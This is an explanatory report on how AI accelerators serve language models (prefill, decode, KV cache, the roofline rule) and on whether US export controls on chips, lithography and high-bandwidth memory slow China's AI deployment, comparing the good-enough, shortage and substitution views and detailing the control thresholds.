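# AI inference on chips made with older processes, and whether export controls slow AI deployment

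## How AI chips serve a model, and what an older process means

Inference means running a finished AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or a block of code. Training is the earlier computation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, from data. Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The most capable accelerators come from factories that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and US export controls keep both those machines and the best finished chips out of China. Chinese companies therefore increasingly depend on accelerators that Chinese factories make with older equipment. Whether this slows a country's use of AI, or only its training of new models, depends partly on what a chip does during inference and which parts of that work suffer when the chip is made with an older process.

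### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user pastes a long email into a chatbot and asks for a reply, software first cuts the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Each token passes through every layer as a list of numbers, which the chip multiplies by the model's weights. In the part of each layer called attention, the chip also compares the token with the tokens before it.

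The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, so the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. In every layer, prefill also computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens need for their comparisons. The chip keeps these in memory as the KV cache. Without it, the chip would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that with the cache, the attention work for a text of n tokens grows with the square of n instead of the cube.

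Decode, the second stage, writes the answer one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software picks one, and that token becomes the next input. Each token depends on the last, so the chip cannot compute them in parallel. At every step it reads the weights and the KV cache from memory again, and does very little arithmetic with each byte. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, compared the two stages on Nvidia's A100. In the feed-forward part of each layer, which holds most of the weights, the chip did about 95 operations per byte during prefill and about 8 during decode. The gap varies with the model, the prompt length and the number of users. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, puts it at roughly a hundredfold for Alibaba's Qwen3.

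The KV cache can also take up a lot of memory. Its size is twice the product of the number of layers, the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention step), the number of values stored per head, the number of tokens so far, and the bytes per value. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this formula to Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, whose weights fill 140 GB at 16 bits each. One conversation of about 4,000 tokens adds 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens adds 43 GB. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation is slightly larger than the weights.

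### Speed for one user, output for all

Users notice two delays. Time to first token is the time between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer, and is mostly prefill and queueing. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, and depends on decode. Which delay matters more depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues fixed the answer at 128 tokens and lengthened the prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, prefill began to take longer than decode at around 2,000 prompt tokens.

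The company that pays for the chips tracks a third quantity, throughput per chip, which is the number of tokens per second that a chip produces for all its users combined. Throughput largely determines the cost of a token. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems*, say that an operator has to keep response times under a promised limit while getting as much throughput as the budget allows.

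Batching is the main way to raise throughput. The chip computes the next token for many users' requests in one step, so it reads the weights only once for the whole group. But each user has a separate KV cache, as the Belgian research institute imec points out in *What is your GPU*, and the chip must read all of these caches at every step. A bigger batch therefore produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so every user in the batch waits longer for the next token.

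How To Scale Your Model calculates the trade-off for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on eight of Google's TPU v5e accelerators, with 8,192 tokens of text per user. It covers the model as Meta released it and a variant with a KV cache one-fifth the size. The figures are theoretical ceilings.

| Users in the batch | Original cache: tokens/s, all users | Original cache: tokens/s, each user | Small cache: tokens/s, all users | Small cache: tokens/s, each user |
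|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 201 | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 659 | 82 | 1,429 | 179 |
| 16 | 788 | 49 | 2,212 | 138 |
| 64 | does not fit in memory | – | 3,757 | 59 |

With the original cache, going from one user to sixteen roughly quadruples total output and cuts each user's speed to a quarter. Shrinking the cache lets more users fit into memory and reduces the data read at each step. Tests on A100 chips by Wang and colleagues showed the same trade-off between total output and speed per user. Throughput rose with batch size and then levelled off, while the delay per token kept rising.

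### The roofline rule

A simple rule predicts whether arithmetic or memory holds a chip back. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, stated it for ordinary processors, and chip designers now apply it to AI:

attainable operations per second = the lesser of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

On a graph, attainable speed rises with the number of operations per byte, then levels off at the chip's peak, a shape that gives the rule its name. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one could do slightly more than four times as much arithmetic per second, but it was no faster on a program that did less than one operation per byte.

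The rule gives a quick estimate of decode speed. If a model uses 10 GB of weights for each token and a chip reads 4 TB per second from memory, one pass over the weights takes 2.5 milliseconds. The chip can therefore complete at most 400 decode steps a second, however fast its arithmetic is, and a single user gets at most 400 tokens a second. Fifty users who share each read could together get 20,000 tokens a second, or 400 each, if the chip didn't also have to read their caches. If each user has a cache of 0.2 GB, the chip must read 20 GB per step instead of 10, and the limit falls to 200 steps a second, or 10,000 tokens in all. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) makes the same calculation for a model with 14 GB of weights on an A100, which reads about 2 TB per second. Each token takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 145 tokens a second.

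If each weight in the example takes one byte, 10 GB holds 10 billion weights. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 20 billion operations in total. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second finishes them in 20 microseconds. With one user, its arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99 per cent of each 2.5-millisecond step, and keeping them busy would take about 125 users. A chip with the same memory but half the peak arithmetic speed would serve one user, or fifty, just as quickly.

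Prefill is slower on the second chip. A 5,000-token prompt needs 100 trillion operations, which take at least 0.1 seconds on the first chip and at least 0.2 seconds on the second. Halving the memory bandwidth instead would halve decode speed but barely affect prefill.

The technical case that weaker chips can still serve models well rests mainly on this reasoning, but there are exceptions. Large batches bring decode closer to being limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. In simulations for *SPAD* (2025), a design study of separate chips for the two stages, decode chips with reduced arithmetic fell behind a modelled Nvidia H100 once the batch reached 256 users. *SPAD* describes such batches as rare, because the caches fill the memory and users will not wait. But operators also use large batches to lower the cost per token, so a shortage of arithmetic affects bulk service at the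 lowest price more than quick answers for a few users. In prefill, very short prompts reuse each weight too little to keep the arithmetic units busy, and very long ones put more pressure on memory.

Sharing weights among users is harder with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The chip reads few weights for a single user, but fifty users' tokens call on many different experts, and the chip has to read all of those. A large model also needs several chips, which must exchange results at each layer. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one common kind of exchange takes at least 30 microseconds on an eight-GPU Nvidia H100 machine, even for a single byte. Generating a token requires many exchanges. Real services therefore run below the limit the roofline sets.

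### Process nodes and lithography

To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the material beneath, and repeats this for each layer. A process node is one generation of this manufacturing, named after a length such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres. The journalist Samuel Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s this number matched two dimensions on the chip, the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and half the spacing of the wires. Later node names stopped matching these dimensions. Transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, while those at Intel's 22-nanometre node had 26-nanometre gates. On a "5-nanometre" chip, the gates are 48 nanometres apart and the closest wires are 36 nanometres apart.

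A process name such as "7 nanometres" has become a label for a generation, so two factories' 7-nanometre processes may differ. The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide, and Moore gives a figure of about 100 million for the 7-nanometre class.

Printing finer patterns requires light with a shorter wavelength. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and can print features as small as 38 nanometres, according to *Light and lasers*, an explainer by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At the 7- and 5-nanometre nodes, the silicon fins that form the body of each transistor repeat every 18 to 28 nanometres, according to *Self-aligned quadruple patterning*, an article from the optics society SPIE. A single DUV exposure cannot print fins that close together.

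Factories without EUV get around the limit by using several patterning steps. They can split a dense pattern over several exposures, or multiply the lines after printing them. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory prints a line, deposits a thin film along both its sides, and removes the original so that two finer lines remain. A second round turns two into four. Each added step takes time and adds a risk of misaligned layers. EUV avoids many of these steps. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that this also reduces the build-up of alignment errors.

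Repeated DUV patterning works at 7 nanometres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had run a 7-nanometre process in volume without EUV for more than a year when it announced high-volume deliveries from N7+, the first commercial EUV process, in October 2019. Below that level the method gets harder. According to the Bits&Chips article *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV*, Intel stumbled when it tried quadruple patterning in volume for its 10-nanometre chips. The article is about a patent application in which Huawei and Chinese partners describe the technique, apparently for use in 5-nanometre-class chips. The older processes that matter for Chinese AI are the 7-nanometre class and extensions of it that rely on repeated DUV patterning.

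### What a denser process buys

More transistors per square millimetre allow more arithmetic units on the same area of silicon, and smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. TSMC's research page *Logic* lists its 5-nanometre process as having about 1.84 times the logic density of its 7-nanometre process, and either 15 per cent more speed or 30 per cent less power. The power saving is equivalent to about 1.4 times as many operations per joule. By TSMC's figures, the next full step, to 3 nanometres, increased density roughly 1.6 times again and cut power by more than 30 per cent. These figures cover only logic circuits. An accelerator also uses energy to fetch data from memory, and a better logic process reduces that energy much less.

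Most of the memory bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than from the logic process. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and that other companies make in other factories. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a bandwidth of up to 819 GB per second for a stack of HBM3, the type on Nvidia's H100, and up to 2,048 GB per second for a stack of HBM4, the type on Nvidia's newest chips. A designer can add bandwidth by fitting faster stacks or more of them. From 2012 to 2022, the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips grew 17-fold, while their arithmetic speed grew 80-fold on one standard measure.

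The logic process still affects memory somewhat. The processor needs circuits along its edge to connect to the HBM stacks, and a denser process leaves room for more memory on the processor itself, so it can access the HBM somewhat less often. Language models are too big for this to help much. The US companies Cerebras and Groq built chips that used only on-chip memory, and Ma and Patterson note that both later had to add external memory.

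A chip from an older process can therefore decode about as fast as a newer one at modest batch sizes, if its maker can get equally good memory. It will be slower at prefill and use more energy for the same arithmetic.

### The companies and the controls

SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines. Huawei's Ascend accelerators began in 2019 with the 910, which TSMC manufactured. After US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, SMIC made the 910B, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The line reached the Ascend 950 in 2026. Nvidia, the US market leader, released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, followed by the Blackwell generation and, in 2026, Rubin.

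Export controls act on this chain at several points. Some cover finished accelerators, and related rules stop foreign foundries from making chips for listed companies such as Huawei. Others cover chipmaking machines, above all lithography. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the machine controls to hold SMIC to roughly 5-nanometre density until at least the end of the decade, because pushing DUV further would lower output and raise costs. By the roofline rule, that limit mainly affects prefill, large batches and energy use. Controls on memory restrict the supply of HBM, which affects every token of decode. Controls on remote use apply to accelerators outside China that serve Chinese customers over a network.

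## Three views on whether export controls slow deployment

People who agree that chips made with older processes can decode well still disagree about how export controls affect deployment, the use of AI models across an economy. The good-enough view is that older chips serve existing models well, so the controls hold back the training of frontier models but leave deployment largely unrestricted. The shortage view is that serving a whole country takes more chips than China can make, so the controls slow deployment too. The substitution view is that the controls slow deployment for now but also bring Chinese suppliers the customers, money and engineering help they need to replace Nvidia.

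### Good enough for inference

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, described the good-enough view to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, on 30 November 2026 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). He said the gap between the best Chinese and US models could last "for quite some time", and pointed to the high cost of large training clusters. But he thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical models affordable and widely available. He said a country can get more computing power by installing more chips, and that the cost of running them determines how widely people use AI.

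In the same article, Chen Jing, a vice-president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, argues that Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many of the same tasks as Nvidia's H200. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and Chen says its main strength is language-model inference.

Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, goes further and says that the process, whether 5 or 7 nanometres, "is not the core". He argues that customers want good computing results. Zuhair's *Huawei Executive Says Chip Process Isn't Key to Scaling Compute Capabilities* reports Zhang's claim that a single card such as the Ascend 910B generates 2,400 tokens a second, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. Zhang also claims three times the operating efficiency of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened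 to comply with export rules.

A gap of 50 milliseconds between tokens gives each user 20 tokens a second, so one card at that rate serves up to 120 people at once, and a million cards serve up to 120 million. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, but they don't all ask questions at the same moment. Zhang's figures would therefore leave China with plenty of capacity for ordinary chat. But they cover only decode, the stage least affected by an older process, and Zhang gives them without a model or prompt length. Each card would serve far fewer users if the model were large and the conversations long. Software agents that work all day would also occupy capacity for much longer than a person does.

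DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer and Huawei customer, said on 1 December 2026 that its live service had validated Ascend chips for inference "at the highest standards" (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Because DeepSeek is also Huawei's close partner, its measured service figures are better evidence than its endorsement.

Some supporters of tighter controls share part of this view. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that Washington should tighten its restrictions because those then in force did little to limit China's access to hardware suitable for inference. But its example was the H20, an Nvidia chip, so it leaves open whether Chinese factories can supply comparable chips in volume.

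The good-enough view also depends on electricity being cheap enough to run less efficient chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, considers the extreme case of a chip that is a quarter as efficient. Such a chip uses four times the electricity for each token, so its power bill is lower only where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. That condition is hard to meet if power is the only cost, but easier if the less efficient chips are also cheaper to buy for the work they do.

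Xiang and Chen describe the present and don't say how long it will last. Their view covers models that already exist, so it would count against them if Chinese services capped usage, turned customers away or raised prices because they lacked chips, but not if a new model were delayed. In November 2026 Tencent said that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent's delay is consistent with Xiang and Chen's view. Alibaba's warning is harder to reconcile with it, because other companies rent Alibaba's cloud to run models as well as to train them.

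### Too few chips to serve a country

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made a detailed case for the shortage view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written after the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China. McGuire says the original 2022 controls were meant to hinder China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale", so on his reading they targeted deployment from the start.

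McGuire argues that Huawei's chips are less powerful than US chips and that Huawei can't make enough of them to compensate. By arithmetic speed, the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's when he wrote, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. Even when he assumed production at double the highest public estimates for 2025, Huawei's output came to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power that year and 2 per cent in 2027. He expects the shortage to get worse because Chinese demand will grow exponentially while domestic supply grows linearly.

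Later estimates support McGuire's conclusion more than his chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the number in McGuire's aggressive case. But Huawei's computing output in 2026 is still expected to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's production and the performance of its chips have grown too.

The strongest technical argument on the good-enough side is that decode depends on memory bandwidth, so arithmetic speed is the wrong measure of a country's capacity for inference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and still only 3.2 per cent by bandwidth, if Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. It expects scarce memory to be the main limit at first, then weak performance per chip by 2028, and it thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

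In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, said that developers trained the systems of the time on around 20,000 chips, few enough that the recent export controls would not have an immediate effect. He suggested that the real question might be whether China had the computing power to serve large numbers of users, and he left it open. His host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that demand could rise exponentially if models used more test-time compute, the computation a model does while it answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, was more definite, saying in *The AI Diffusion Framework* in February 2025 that China still faced "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment".

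The shortage view is weakest in its evidence about demand. Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's shows how far Huawei trails a company that supplies much of the world, but not how many chips Chinese users need. McGuire supports his claim about exponential demand with the growth of frontier training runs, whose use of computing power has multiplied by about 4.2 each year since 2018. Demand for inference may grow faster or slower than that.

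China's restrictions on Nvidia's chips also complicate McGuire's case. He read Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then licensed the H200, but Nvidia reported in 2026 that it could not sell every H200 product its licences covered because of Chinese restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Either the shortage was less painful than McGuire supposed, or Beijing was willing to bear it to help its own chip industry.

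Several years of falling prices, fast answers and rising use on mostly Chinese chips would count against the shortage view. This is hard to test because some Chinese AI runs on smuggled and licensed Nvidia chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, show restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ending up in China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* that Nvidia's current Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in late November. Growth in Chinese AI use is therefore weak evidence about Chinese chips unless providers disclose which hardware produced the tokens.

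### A shortage that pays for Nvidia's replacement

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the substitution argument in a statement to two committees of the US House of Representatives on 1 December 2026. He said restrictions on US suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. EconoTimes quotes him comparing the situation with mobile networks: "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G". Huang had told investors in May 2025 that the controls had closed a $50 billion market to US companies and strengthened their Chinese competitors.

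Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to China, but Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, gives a similar account. In Udinmwen's *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (2026), he thanks the US government for enabling China's semiconductor supply chain "to truly grow". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, disagrees with Huang on policy and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers.

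The argument depends partly on money. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment, packaging and memory rose sharply around the end of November as US restrictions tightened. High share prices make it easier to raise money for new factories, but they reflect investors' hopes rather than actual production.

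Engineering matters as much. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits, exposing bottlenecks and giving Nvidia a reason to fix them. Epoch AI describes how the same feedback loop could form around Huawei. Export controls send more work to Huawei's Ascend chips, and scarcity pushes Chinese developers to write low-level code. Huawei could use the problems they run into to improve CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, and to design better chips, which would attract more work.

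*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 21 October 2026) argues that this exchange is well under way. Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, can't buy the computing power it needs. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core software tools. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*, an article in The Information, cites two people familiar with the work who said that DeepSeek was also helping to shape Huawei's future chips.

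*Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, chair of Huawei's supervisory board, told new recruits that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. He also said rapid change in AI might weaken the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA.

These dates can be partly reconciled with Epoch AI's, because DeepSeek could run mostly on Ascend chips in 2028 while Huawei still made only a few per cent of Nvidia's output. A supplier can replace Nvidia at one company, or even across the Chinese market, without providing as much computing power as Nvidia would have sold there. Substitution would end the slowdown only if Chinese production also grew enough to meet demand.

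Huawei's growth depends on which controls apply. A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei. Limits on lithography machines and HBM restrict what Huawei can deliver to those customers, however much they will pay. The substitution argument is therefore stronger against the chip ban than against controls on machines and memory.

It is also unclear how much of the shift the controls cause. Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, argues that the United States is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. He also stresses, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, that Beijing discourages its companies from buying Nvidia chips and set up a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. If Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, lifting the controls would not restore the market Huang wants back. The controls might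 still hasten the change. Ma Jihua, another analyst Tao quotes, said that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed the move to domestic chips for inference.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, offers an early test of these views. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If DeepSeek abandons Ascend training again, that would count against the substitution view, as would a rush back to Nvidia whenever sales resume. If the training succeeds, that would weaken the good-enough view's claim that the controls hit training hardest.

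### The facts that divide them

The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips depends on the measure. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, with the decode version of Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. If the B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Supporters of the good-enough view can cite the price comparison, while those who stress the shortage can cite the arithmetic. Neither measure shows how many tokens a live service produces at an acceptable speed.

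Software greatly affects that number. Epoch AI cites a test on a rack of Nvidia chips in which one serving program produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228, at the same speed for each user. Poor software could therefore waste much of the capacity of Huawei's hardware. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software and tools "already mature and well developed", but Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

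Energy matters to all three views. If China can build power stations quickly and sell electricity cheaply, inefficient chips mainly raise costs. If grid connections or local power supplies run short, each inefficient chip also uses power that a more efficient one could use to serve more people.

Estimates of chip numbers differ less than the conclusions people draw from them. Even generous estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia, but Xiang's argument depends on having enough chips for the services Chinese people and companies want, at a price they will pay, not on Huawei catching up. Agents and models that reason at length before answering increase the number of chips needed, while smaller models and more efficient software reduce it.

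How firms divide their chips between training and service may matter most for interpreting the evidence. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving users and 40,000 training its next model, and it loses 20,000 to a new rule. If it takes all of them from training, its users notice nothing and the controls appear to affect only frontier models. If it takes them from service, the same loss appears as slower deployment. McGuire expected Chinese companies to use imported H200s mainly for training, which would leave more of the service work to domestic chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that shortage will reach users without knowing how each company divides its chips.

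## Which export controls reach chips used for inference

US export rules apply to hardware regardless of what the buyer later runs on it, so how much a rule restricts inference depends on which hardware property it limits.

### The first thresholds, October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it reached both limits the rule set. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 GB per second for exchanging data with other chips, not counting traffic between the chip and its own memory.

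Fast links between chips matter most in training, which spreads one computation over thousands of chips. Nvidia's A100 reached the export limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed, so Nvidia made the A800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but links of only 400 GB per second. The A800 worked as well as the A100 for models that fit on one chip and lost some speed only for models spread over several chips.

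The 2022 rule also required suppliers to get a licence before providing chipmaking machines to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly the 16-nanometre class or better. The Dutch government had never licensed ASML's EUV machines for China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for the more capable DUV models too. Such limits work slowly because Chinese factories keep the machines they already own. The limits also cannot target training or inference separately, because SMIC could use the same wafers to make chips for either.

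### A formula that counts arithmetic

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put two measures in its place:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts. Die area is the area of the processor's silicon, excluding any part made with older, flat transistors.

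For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds worked as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notice to the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |

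The density test was meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. The Bureau's main reason for the new limits was that it had learned some uncontrolled chips could train models almost as well as the controlled ones. Its background section also warns that China wants advanced chips to develop and deploy AI that would help it surpass the US military. But neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip decodes.

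### How the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these thresholds. It kept the H100's large processor, disabled or slowed most of the arithmetic, and attached more and faster memory. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic and, like the rule, exclude the speedup for matrices that contain many zeros. They also include the H200, which later became subject to its own rule, for comparison.

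| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density (die of 814 mm²) | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 | 141 |

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the licence threshold. The H20's is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400. At 2,400, a density of 1.6 would have triggered the notice requirement, but below that the density limit is 3.2. The H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or smaller, its density would have reached 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to notify the Bureau.

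The H20 is faster than the H100 in decode. For a model that uses 10 GB of weights per token, at one byte per weight, the H20 needs 2.5 milliseconds to read the weights and the H100 needs 3.0, so a single user gets at most 400 tokens a second from the H20 and 335 from the H100. With a hundred users, each with a cache of 0.2 GB, the chip must read 30 GB per step, which takes 7.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 9.0 on the H100. The H20's arithmetic for that step takes about 7 milliseconds, so memory reads still limit its speed.

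The H100 is faster, by contrast, at prefill, the stage when the model processes the prompt. For the same model, a 5,000-token prompt takes at least 0.34 seconds on the H20 and 0.05 on the H100. A chatbot user would hardly notice the difference, but an operator whose customers sent long documents and wanted short answers would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s for prefill. The 2023 rule therefore did restrict inference, but mostly at the prefill stage.

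Dropping the test for link speed between chips also helped Nvidia. The H20 could exchange data with other chips at 900 GB per second, as fast as the H100 and more than twice as fast as the A800. Faster links make it easier to serve models too large for one chip.

### Memory, December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers stacks with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack provides 819 GB per second on about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 GB per second per square millimetre. The rule also covers memory that foreign companies make with US technology, so it applies to the South Korean suppliers Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce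 Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules to Restrict Development*, the Bureau also tightened the limits on chipmaking machines that day and announced 140 additions to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need special licences.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects Chinese-made inference chips more directly than any other, because it left Chinese companies with only the HBM they had stockpiled or could make themselves. But it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. For several months, Chinese companies could still buy H20s, each with 96 GB of HBM3, though they could not legally import the memory separately.

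### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain closed AI models. The second control could have affected inference directly, because a company needs a copy of the weights wherever it runs a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That same month, the Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach US export rules, since Huawei had probably used US technology to make them. The warning could deter buyers in other countries, but the US government has little means of enforcing it inside China.

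US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The requirement targeted the features that made the H20 good for inference. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

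### Terms for the H200

Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales became a rule on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, is close to both.

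Memory bandwidth had thus become part of the published test for finished chips, but at a level that excluded only chips better than the H200 and MI325X. An applicant must also meet several conditions:

- The chips must leave for China from the United States, after an independent US laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.
- Exports of a product to China, measured by TPP, may not exceed half of what US customers have received since it went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000.
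- Sales to China must not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers.
- The buyer must keep out military and other barred users, including those who would connect remotely.

Under the last condition, a buyer that rents out its chips must control access to them for both "AI model training and inference". It also may not give a barred user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s could therefore break its license terms just by letting a military customer query a model.

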